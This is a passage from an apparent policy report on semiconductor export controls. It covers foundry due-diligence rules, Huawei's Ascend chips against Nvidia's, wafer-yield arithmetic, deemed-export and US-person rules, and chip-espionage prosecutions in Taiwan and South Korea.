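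Several such dies in one package could still be powerful together, but a foundry that does the packaging itself would see that. The November rule removed the foundry's own count as well as the outside packager's. BIS could have kept the foundry's count for 16- to 12-nanometer chips with little loss of security. The rule is much easier to justify at 7 nanometers and below, where a fairly small die can do a lot of AI work and a mistake like the one with Sophgo is serious. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and restoring the foundry's count for 16- to 12-nanometer chips would be a sensible change.

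Smaller companies outside China will also lose business. The companies that relied on the two transistor counts were mostly small fabless firms without approved status, according to ETNews. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean. A Malaysian start-up with no Chinese connections now has to wait for a decision in Washington before TSMC can make it a 12-nanometer chip, while an Indian competitor with the same product does not. Start-ups therefore have a reason to put their headquarters in India, and the Malaysian government has a reason to want a foundry outside American control.

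American companies also worry about their sales. In its March 2025 comments on the January rule, SIA (2025) told the Commerce Department that about 70% of the US chip industry's revenue comes from customers abroad, and asked for a comprehensive evaluation of export control policy. The association represents companies that would profit from looser rules. Even so, the burden on honest customers is real, and it grows with the number of countries that have designers.

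### What an ownership check can find

The rule makes the foundry responsible for knowing who owns or controls its customers. BIS expects "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control from Country Group D:5 or Macau. According to The Straits Times, TSMC has issued new guidance instructing staff to check a customer's operating locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia.

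For a listed company, most of this information is public. For a private start-up, the amount available depends on what the company discloses and on how good the business registry is in each country where it has an owner. A designer with a Chinese ultimate parent can't use any of the routes, but one with a Chinese minority investor may still be able to use all of them, even if that investor has a great deal of influence. TSMC's interest in major shareholders suggests that it doesn't want to rely on the legal minimum.

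A designer's ownership can change after the foundry's check. Approved designers must report material changes promptly, and BIS can suspend or remove them from the list. Authorized designers appear in the foundry's quarterly reports, so BIS may learn of a change a few months late, which is about as long as a chip order can take to produce.

The more serious limit of an ownership check is that it doesn't reveal who will buy the finished chips. TSMC knew that Sophgo was Chinese, but even a complete list of Sophgo's shareholders might not have shown that the dies would end up in Huawei's products. The November rule would have stopped the order anyway, because it requires a license for any order from a Chinese designer. The problem remains for designers in trusted countries, so foundries have to watch for orders that are too large for the customer's known business.

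Objections to the cost of this work predate the November rule. The 50% ownership rule that BIS suspended in November 2025 would have made exporters trace the owners of every customer. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm that represents technology companies, told Axios (*How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*, 2025) that American firms could end up "chasing ownership records" while the government returned their license applications without action. A senior executive at Exiger, which sells supply chain screening, replied that the rule provided necessary clarity. Neither man was neutral. Foundries are better placed to do these checks than most exporters because they have hundreds of customers instead of tens of thousands and work with each one for a year or more before producing the first wafer.

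### Who does the work

BIS put most of the burden on the foundries because only a few companies can make these chips and each of them knows many designers. This concentration makes the foundries both a chokepoint and a practical place to collect information, and that would still be true with twice as many designers.

BIS can't delegate the approvals, however. It estimated that the January rule would add 375 license applications a year. When it postponed the deadline for authorized designers in April 2026, it said it also needed more time to process applications for approval. It expected the extension to lead to 75 more requests for official opinions and 20 more approved designers.

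Both estimates are small compared with TSMC's customer list, and BIS made them before the November rule. Now every Chinese phone, car and television chip at 16 nanometers or below needs a license, and home-grown designers in Vietnam, the UAE and the five newly named countries can avoid needing one only by getting approved. If applications pile up, honest companies will suffer first, because a designer still waiting after 180 days loses its authorized status.

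The backlog could also become a security problem. Officials with too many applications have less time for each, and a suspicious start-up is harder to spot among 300 ordinary ones than among 30. BIS could reduce the backlog by exempting the older processes or by hiring more staff.

Indian start-ups such as Mindgrove design 28-nanometer chips, which the presumption doesn't cover. Each time one moves to 16 nanometers or below, a foundry will have to investigate another company, and from 2027 BIS will probably have another application to decide.

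## What skilled designers achieve with less advanced factories: China

China is the best available test of what skilled designers can achieve without the most advanced factories. It has more chip designers than any other country except perhaps the United States, and some of the strongest work at Huawei, which designs AI chips. But export controls bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei and prevent Chinese factories from buying the machines needed for the newest processes. Huawei's largest systems now rival Nvidia's racks in total computing power, but they need several times as many chips and far more electricity, and Huawei can't build many of them.

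### Huawei's chips in 2026

Huawei sells its accelerators under the name Ascend. Its 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions that have the same processor dies but different memory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, compared Huawei's chips with Nvidia's in September 2026. The table adds each chip's total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules.

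| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 12,700 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 54,000 |
| Memory | 128 GB | 128 GB | up to 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Foundry for the processor dies | TSMC for many | mainly SMIC | mainly SMIC | TSMC |
| Estimated units, 2026 | 430,000 | 750,000 | 320,000 | part of Nvidia's 5.9 million |

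*China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the 910C's TPP at 80% of the H200's.

On paper, Huawei's new chip, the 950, is more than a third weaker than its old one, the 910C. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies (the Sophgo case), but the 950 depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry. SMIC's best process in mass production, a 7-nanometer one called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chip, Rubin.

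Huawei's 950 does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. Huawei's chips compare better per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but only the same memory bandwidth.

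### Where the 5.3% and 2.2% figures come from

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and expects it to fall to 2.2% in 2027. These figures match the high scenario in CFR's analysis, which gives about 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027. CFR meant this scenario to be generous to Huawei. In its median scenario, Huawei makes under 3% of Nvidia's computing power, and that share falls to 1% by 2027.

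CFR's generous scenario proved more accurate for 2025. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year, double the highest public estimates, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made that many. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips, halfway between CFR's two scenarios.

To add up chips of different strengths, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. A 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.8:

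(1,070,000 × 0.5) + (430,000 × 0.8) ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips amount to 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's share is just under 4%. More than two fifths of Huawei's total comes from chips with foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. Chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide only about 120,000 H100-equivalents, equal to 0.5% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects that figure to be around 1% in 2028.

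Including Cambricon, another Chinese designer, and Google would reduce the Chinese share from 5.3% to about 4.4%. CFR calculated that Cambricon would add about 12% to Huawei's total if it met its goal of selling 300,000 chips, and that Google's accelerators would add 34% to Nvidia's.

### Getting more good chips from each wafer

Huawei's clearest concession to SMIC is the size of its dies. The 910C joins two dies of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 joins two of about 400 mm². If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

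yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so Epoch AI assumes, for illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. At the same defect density, 35% of 400 mm² chips and 18% of 665 mm² chips would work.

A standard wafer has room for about 140 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger ones. With these yields, it would produce 25 complete two-die chips of the new size or 7 of the old. Each new chip has only 63% of the old one's TPP, but a wafer of new chips provides more than twice as much total computing power. A chip with lower specifications than its predecessor can therefore be a very good design for a factory with low yields.

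Spare circuits, like those in Nvidia's H100, save some of the remaining dies, and a designer who expects more defects can include more spares. At the defect density above, a 400 mm² die has one defect on average. If it could still work with any single defect, its yield would rise from 35% to 72%. The real gain is smaller because a defect in a circuit without a spare still ruins the die, and the spares take up space.

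Huawei can also put more silicon into each package. It plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be four times as fast as the 950, although SMIC's next process will probably be only 20% denser. The remaining factor of about 3.3 has to come mostly from larger dies or more of them. Packaging mistakes then become more expensive, because one bad connection can waste several good dies and their memory.

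Huawei wants to stack processor dies on top of each other in its AI accelerators from 2030, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that its first phone chip to use the technique, in 2026, has 54% more transistors for its footprint and uses 41% less power. Phone chips are much easier to stack. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of randomly matched pairs contain two good dies. Accelerator dies of 800 mm² would have a yield of 12%, so only about 1% of pairs would contain two good dies. Accelerators also produce far more heat. Nvidia is likely to ship stacked accelerators in 2028, on a denser process.

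### Fitting chips, memory and models to each other

AI models tolerate low-precision arithmetic well, so designers can make chips faster by using fewer bits for each number. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit or 4-bit floating-point numbers. The 950 supports both, including the 4-bit format MXFP4, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. It performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, while the 910C performs about 0.8 quadrillion 16-bit operations. A model that works well with 4-bit numbers can therefore run about 2.5 times as fast on the 950 as on the 910C, even though the 950 has a lower TPP. Nvidia's chips use the same method, so it helps Huawei without closing the gap with Nvidia.

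Huawei designed two versions of the 950 in response to the shortage of HBM. An AI model answers a question in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and rereads its parameters from memory for each piece. Slower memory is adequate for prefill, so the 950PR probably uses a cheaper kind that China already makes in large quantities. Huawei saves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better suited to decode.

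Model developers can also adapt to the chips they have. Recent models often consist of many small networks, called experts, and send each piece of text through only a few of them. A developer can spread the experts over hundreds of chips, so that each chip has less to store and compute. The chips then exchange many tiny messages, which suits Huawei's large systems. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had earlier adapted its training to the H800, a chip whose connections Nvidia had slowed to comply with US rules.

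Adapting to the Ascend has been harder. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers helping on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's. Huawei's software could improve quickly now that large Chinese AI companies depend on it and report its faults.

### A Huawei system against an Nvidia rack

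Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks so that they work almost as one machine. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 GPUs in a single rack.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | NVL72 with B300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Total TPP | 4.9 million | 3.9 million |
| 4-bit operations per second | no native support | 972 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | about 1,230 | 576 |
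| Electricity | roughly 640 kW | roughly 140 kW |

The electricity figure for the CloudMatrix is an estimate based on a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and its computers use 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A CloudMatrix has 384 chips, each counted as 0.8 H100-equivalents, for a total of about 307. At the site's rate, it would need about 640 kilowatts. It may need somewhat less, because the site also has older Ascend chips.

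The Huawei system has 25% more TPP than the NVL72 and twice its memory bandwidth. It uses more than five times as many chips and over four times as much electricity, or three to four times as much electricity per unit of computing power. It loses its lead at low precision because it has to run 4-bit models in number formats with more bits. At 16 bits, it performs about 300 quadrillion operations per second, less than a third of the NVL72's speed at 4 bits.

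Its lead also shrinks in practice. CFR reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C to be 60% as good as an H100, while its specifications suggest 80%. At 60%, 384 of them equal about 230 H100s, slightly fewer than the 245 that an NVL72 equals according to its specifications.

China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China as the leader in energy and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, likewise describe China's huge expansion of power generation as a way to narrow the AI gap. But power is useful for AI only if China has the chips to use it. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate that the Inner Mongolia site,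 one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Huawei's next system will be much larger. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a demonstration version with 1,024 Ascend 950s and a full version with up to 8,192. The full version would perform about 16,400 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, about as many as 17 NVL72 racks (1,224 GPUs).

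Nvidia's rack lets all 72 chips exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't do this with 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in a hierarchy of racks and groups, and messages between distant chips share links that may be congested. The system's performance will depend on whether software can keep most of the traffic local, and Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show this. Huawei also can't build many of these systems. Even in its generous scenario, CFR expected Huawei to have enough chips for only about 600 systems by the end of 2027, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks.

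### What design has not replaced

Without extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes. This is slower and more expensive, and each additional pass is another chance for a mistake. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of a 5-nanometer process before the end of the decade. TSMC plans to produce at 1.6 nanometers by 2028, so it will probably keep its twofold lead in transistor density.

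Memory is the tightest limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls took effect, and Huawei will probably use up its share in 2026. After that it will depend on smuggling and on two Chinese manufacturers, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, whose HBM is about two generations behind. CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025. Analysts expect that to rise to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

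Epoch AI's breakdown of the gap shows what more memory will achieve. It compares Nvidia with a Huawei that has only Chinese HBM:

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing power per GB | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | about 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | about 100 times |

China's memory supply will improve a great deal, but Nvidia's chips will provide much more computing power per gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese factories supplied it in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

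Processor wafers are less scarce than memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, rising to 80,000 in 2027. At 25 chips per wafer, as in the yield example, a million Ascend 950s would need 40,000 wafers, less than one month's output. But SMIC has other customers, and production is slow. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from first wafer to finished chip, compared with three months on similar TSMC processes.

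Wafer supply could become the main limit once there is more memory. By June 2026, TSMC was making up to 175,000 wafers a month on its 3-nanometer process alone. Because that process is also twice as dense as SMIC's, its monthly output contains almost six times as many transistors as all of SMIC's advanced wafers, before counting SMIC's lower yields.

Huawei's decisions confirm the shortage and show that its designers can finish chips faster than its suppliers can make them. In mid-September 2026 it was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Within days, Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) reported that it had put foreign sales on hold. Huawei also brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months while admitting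 that supply couldn't keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

### Do the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

Critics argue that export controls push China to build what it would otherwise have bought. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model on this side of the debate, published by Yoon and colleagues in 2026 as *Export controls and strategic adaptation in global supply chains*. An example with invented numbers shows the general logic.

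Suppose that imported chips are worth 10 to a country and home-made chips 6, and that developing its own chips costs 3. If imports are certain to continue, the country gains nothing by spending the 3. If a ban is certain, it spends 3 to get 6. If the probability of a ban is p, the investment pays when

6p > 3, or p > ½

In this example, the country starts investing as soon as it thinks a ban is more likely than not. Selling it chips stops the investment only if it believes the sales will last, and the US has changed its chip rules too often for China to believe that.

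Controls on chipmaking machines and memory have the opposite effect, because they make domestic chips worse or scarcer. If those chips are worth only 2, the investment never pays off. A real government may still invest for military reasons, but it gets less for its money.

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends letting Nvidia and AMD sell China highly capable chips, though not their best, so that China has less incentive to develop its own. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links export controls to faster Chinese chip production, and the shortage of chips to China's efficient open models. These links are correlations, and some of the production would have happened without the controls.

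Chinese companies have turned to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others should raise Huawei's AI chip sales from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. The controls also appear to have redirected Chinese investment toward machines for stacking dies, most of which are free of export controls. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such machine, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter.

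China wanted its own chips long before the US export controls. Its government set up a national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, before the US put the company on the Entity List.

China has also hesitated to buy the American chips on offer. The US approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but two months later the companies were still waiting for Beijing's permission, according to Forkast. CFR interpreted China's earlier refusal of a weaker Nvidia chip as a bargaining tactic. The Brookings proposal can't work if Beijing rejects the chips, whether to bargain or to protect Huawei's market.

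If Beijing did let the H200s in, the proposal would immediately and substantially set back efforts to limit China's computing power. CFR considered sales of three million H200s in a year, which would be more than three times Huawei's total output for 2026. The US would be giving up an assured advantage in the hope that China would later invest less.

US export controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips and investment in them, but the limits on machines and memory have kept supply small. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia will make in 2028. After 2030, China may have its own advanced lithography machines, and the incentive to buy and invest in Chinese chips could matter much more. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls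 can at best slow Huawei and SMIC. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, agrees that controls give the US time and wants it to use that time to invest in its own innovation.

The gap in AI models is much smaller than the gap in chip production. Goujon and colleagues rated the two sides' models as equal in August 2026. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The model gap is smaller partly because Chinese developers don't rely on Huawei alone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the US, and that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total by the end of 2025. Good Chinese models are therefore weak evidence that Chinese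 chips have caught up.

### What this means for a design hub without an advanced factory

Huawei had advantages that no other restricted designer is likely to have. It could use a 7-nanometer factory in China and a large stockpile of foreign memory and dies that TSMC had made by mistake, and its customers included some of the world's largest internet companies. Even with these advantages, its output was less than 4% of Nvidia's.

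India's first commercial factory will start at 28 nanometers, so Indian designers would be in a far worse position than Huawei if foreign foundries stopped serving them. They would struggle even with access to a foreign 12-nanometer process, since matching the TPP of one NVL72 would take about 1,950 of Nvidia's 12-nanometer V100s. They would also need HBM, which India doesn't make.

As long as TSMC serves them, Indian designers start with twice the transistor density that Huawei gets from SMIC. They can also use lower-precision numbers, spare circuits and large systems, as Huawei does, and get more out of each. A government that wants to limit an Indian accelerator company has far more influence through TSMC than through the company's supply of engineers.

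Huawei's progress in building large systems weakens rules that apply to each chip separately. A designer whose chips stay below a performance limit can still connect thousands of them, and a foundry that checks each chip won't detect this. Limits on the total computing power in a data center are harder to get around this way. The November 2026 rule already sets such a limit for data centers that rent to Chinese companies, equivalent to about three NVL72 racks or two and a half CloudMatrix systems.

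## Controls on people and know-how

A former TSMC research director led the work on the process SMIC uses for Huawei's processors, and the development chief at CXMT, China's main maker of high-bandwidth memory, came from Samsung. Governments that restrict chips and machines have therefore tried to restrict engineers too. The democracies with advanced chip industries let engineers emigrate, whereas Britain once barred its skilled artisans from leaving. But export rules limit what engineers may show to foreigners and which factories they may help, and criminal laws punish those who take secrets with them. These controls can slow a rival factory, though they hardly affect ordinary design skill.

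### When showing a drawing counts as an export

US export law covers technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled product. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can happen through a conversation or through an inspection of equipment that reveals the technology. An American company that explains a controlled process to a Chinese engineer in Oregon may therefore need a license, as if it had sent the information to China.

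The rule exempts US permanent residents, as the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains. It also exempts object code, the ready-to-run form of a program, so a foreign student in the United States can use ordinary design software without a deemed-export license.

An American company that sends a circuit description to its own design center in Bengaluru is making an ordinary export to India. The 2023 license requirement for advanced chips doesn't cover India, so the company can apparently send most of what an accelerator team needs without a license. Older national security controls still apply to some technology, such as designs for certain high-performance processor cores. The center also has to check its employees' citizenship, because showing controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in Bengaluru can count as a reexport to China. A center with a Chinese parent company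 isn't exempt just because it is in India, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) note.

In September 2024 BIS added know-how for gate-all-around transistors, which TSMC uses from 2 nanometers on, in *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024). It softened the rule with a general license, which Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies* describes. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, tells its researchers that staff from Group A:5 and A:6 countries raise no deemed-export concerns. Together these give quite different results for engineers who might sit in the same video meeting:

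| Engineer | Access to gate-all-around know-how |
|---|---|
| Indian citizen in Austin | No license needed |
| Indian citizen in Bengaluru | Allowed if the work began by September 6, 2024; later projects probably need a license |
| Chinese citizen in Austin, hired by that date | Allowed, but the employer has to report |
| Chinese citizen in Austin, hired later | License needed |

Most designers work from a process design kit and never see the recipe for making the transistors, so this rule probably affects manufacturing researchers more than design centers.

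JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing* describes the exemptions as an effort to avoid disrupting ongoing research. BIS went further with technology for chipmaking machines, excluding deemed exports from its license requirement for China. Unless another control applies, a Chinese engineer in Oregon can study drawings that her employer would need a license to send to Shanghai. BIS seems to have concluded that American companies can't easily do without their foreign engineers.

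### Americans in Chinese chip factories

The October 2022 controls required "US persons" to get a license before supporting the production of certain chips in China (BIS, 2022). The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as American companies. *Prohibited US Person Activities* (Georgi, Hassoun et al., 2022) lists the factories concerned, which include those making logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below and flash memory with at least 128 layers. Because the rule applied to the person, a license was required even if the equipment had no American content.

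ASML quickly told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American chip equipment makers withdrew staff from the Chinese memory company YMTC. The Wall Street Journal counted 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Nearly all had worked in Silicon Valley, and some now had to choose between their job and their American citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Shanghai chip equipment maker AMEC after about two decades in California, kept his job, and AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese citizen. There seems to be no full count of how many others left, stayed or changed nationality.

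BIS has since narrowed the rule. The version in force in August 2026, eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, covers people who authorize, deliver or service items for advanced factories whose owners are based in Macau or Group D:5. Clerical work and chip packaging are exempt. So are Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or in a Group A:5 or A:6 country, unless a company from Macau or Group D:5 holds a majority stake. This exemption therefore covers an American at an Indian company but not one at a Malaysian or Vietnamese company. Most license applications face a presumption of denial.

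As with BIS's controls on design software, the rule's reach depends more on who makes the chip than on who designs it. An American architect at a Chinese fabless company that has its chips made in Taiwan appears to be outside the rule. If she sends a layout to an advanced SMIC factory, the wording may well cover her, because it includes transmitting "any item" for use in production there.

### Prison sentences in Taiwan and South Korea

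Taiwan prohibits Chinese companies from recruiting its chip engineers without permission. In March 2025 its investigators accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa to open an office in Taiwan and hire there. Since 2022 Taiwan has also treated theft of "national core key technologies" as a national security crime. These technologies include chipmaking at 14 nanometers and below.

The best-known case under that law involved a Japanese supplier. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary and asked former colleagues for confidential information about etching machines for TSMC's 2-nanometer process. Prosecutors said they photographed it for him so that his new employer could improve its machines and win orders. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports sentences of ten years for Chen and two to six years for three TSMC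 employees. The court also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (almost $5 million). This was the first case against a company under this part of the law. In July the Supreme Court upheld the ten-year and six-year sentences, according to CNA's *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞* (2026).

Ten days earlier, prosecutors had indicted four former TSMC employees in Taiwan's first case about core technology allegedly meant for China (Chen, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). They accuse a former deputy manager of copying 21 confidential documents, and the case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network with links to China's military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). The case also involves an alleged plan to recruit chip engineers for China, and prosecutors want a seven-year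 sentence (헤럴드경제, 2026, *TSMC 기밀 중국에 넘기려다 덜미…대만 검찰, 前직원 징역 7년 구형*).

South Korea's largest case concerns CXMT. A Samsung researcher copied about 600 production steps by hand to get around digital security, according to domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage*. In April 2026 a court sentenced a former researcher to seven years in prison, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* puts his payment at $2 million. The same week, a former Samsung manager received six years and four months in a retrial, the Miami Herald reported in *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case*.

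These sentences are severe, but in the Korean case they came very late. A former Samsung executive became CXMT's development chief in 2016, and CXMT was mass-producing 18-nanometer memory by 2023. Chen and Hsiao report in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT* that three later defendants earned three to five times their Samsung salaries. Prosecutors put Samsung's lost sales at about 5 trillion won ($3.6 billion) in 2024 alone. Prison sentences may deter other engineers, but they can't undo the transfer of knowledge. TSMC did better in the Tokyo Electron case, where its own monitoring found the leak soon after the copying.

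### India's new export category

India began licensing exports of advanced chips, chipmaking machines and related know-how on October 23, 2025 (Majumder and Srivastava, *SCOMET Update*, 2025). The new entries make up Category 7 of SCOMET, India's list of controlled civilian and military goods.

*SCOMET List 2025* (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2025) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000, calculated with the same formula as in US law, and computers that contain them. The main US threshold is 4,800, so a chip rated at 5,000 is on the US list but not on India's. Category 7 of India's list also covers technology for developing or producing chips with gate-all-around transistors, and software that reconstructs a chip's layout from microscope images, which is useful for copying someone else's design. The category leaves out most process design kits.

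Category 7 has no entry for the technology needed to design a high-performance chip. An Indian company would need a license to export an accelerator made on a finFET process, but this category apparently doesn't require one to email the chip's layout to a partner abroad. Other Indian controls might still apply. If India wants to reassure the United States about Indian accelerator companies, adding an entry for design technology is an obvious step, but a badly worded one could require a license for every file sent from Bengaluru to California. India already has a general authorization for transfers within one company, which it extended to more items in October 2024, according to TaxGuru (2024). Extending it to chip designs would spare the multinationals most of the paperwork.

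### What a new team can learn from documents

Much design knowledge is easy to pass on. Universities teach it, companies license finished circuit blocks, and the product itself is a file. A designer can also test an idea in simulation many times a day. Some of the skill is tacit, so people learn it by doing and take it with them when they move. Architects, for example, develop a feel for which features are worth their space on the chip. But a small group with that experience can direct many less experienced engineers.

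Manufacturing depends much more on tacit knowledge. Suppose a process has 600 steps and each one leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed. The share that survives all of them is

0.999⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If making a chip takes 600 steps and each step leaves 99.99% of chips unharmed, about 94% survive the whole process. A stolen recipe gives the settings for every step, but a new factory has different machines, and its engineers have to find out why a particular step damages one chip in a thousand. Each experiment can take weeks. One person can't know all 600 steps well, so the knowledge is spread across a team.

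Chinese accelerator start-ups show how quickly design skill can move. Biren, founded in Shanghai in 2019, unveiled an accelerator in August 2022 that it claimed could perform about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, roughly the same as Nvidia's H100. TSMC was to make it on a 7-nanometer process. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended production for Biren because of the new US rules. Biren's figure is a peak speed, and its software was far less mature than Nvidia's. Even so, a new company designed such a chip in only about three years, though it could not replace TSMC as the manufacturer.

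### Engineers who moved to Chinese factories

Liang Mong-song's career is the strongest evidence that one person can matter. He helped develop several generations of TSMC's processes, left for Samsung, and became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. In a letter offering his resignation in 2020, he wrote that SMIC had developed its technology from 28 to 7 nanometers in three years, which usually took other companies a decade or more. He had reason to stress his achievement, but SMIC's later chips support the claim. He also credited more than 2,000 engineers. SMIC already had that workforce when he arrived, along with operating factories and foreign machines.

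Other Chinese projects hired TSMC veterans and failed. In 2020 Nikkei Asia reported that two new foundry companies, HSMC in Wuhan and QXIC in Jinan, had each recruited more than 50 former TSMC employees. HSMC's chief executive was Chiang Shang-yi, who had run research at TSMC. Neither company reached commercial production, and HSMC ran out of money. Hiring experienced people was evidently not enough without reliable funding and a working factory.

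CXMT took about seven years from its founding in 2016 to mass-produce 18-nanometer memory, even with stolen documents, Samsung veterans and ample state funding. That is fast for a newcomer, and CXMT had been making an older generation of memory since about 2019. Its progress matters more for AI than any migration of chip designers, because memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's output.

Lithography is the hardest test so far of controls on know-how. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen. The machine generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial production. Its former employees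 can save the Chinese team years by explaining which approaches failed, but they can't supply the mirrors, so the team also has to reproduce the skills of suppliers ASML relied on, such as the German optics maker Zeiss.

### How many engineers move, and what controls cost

No one regularly counts the chip engineers who change countries. The most quoted number is from 2019, when Nikkei Asia, citing Taiwan's Business Weekly, reported that more than 3,000, almost a tenth of the island's chip research engineers, had left Taiwan for Chinese companies. The estimate is old and rough, and it doesn't separate designers from process engineers or count how many later returned.

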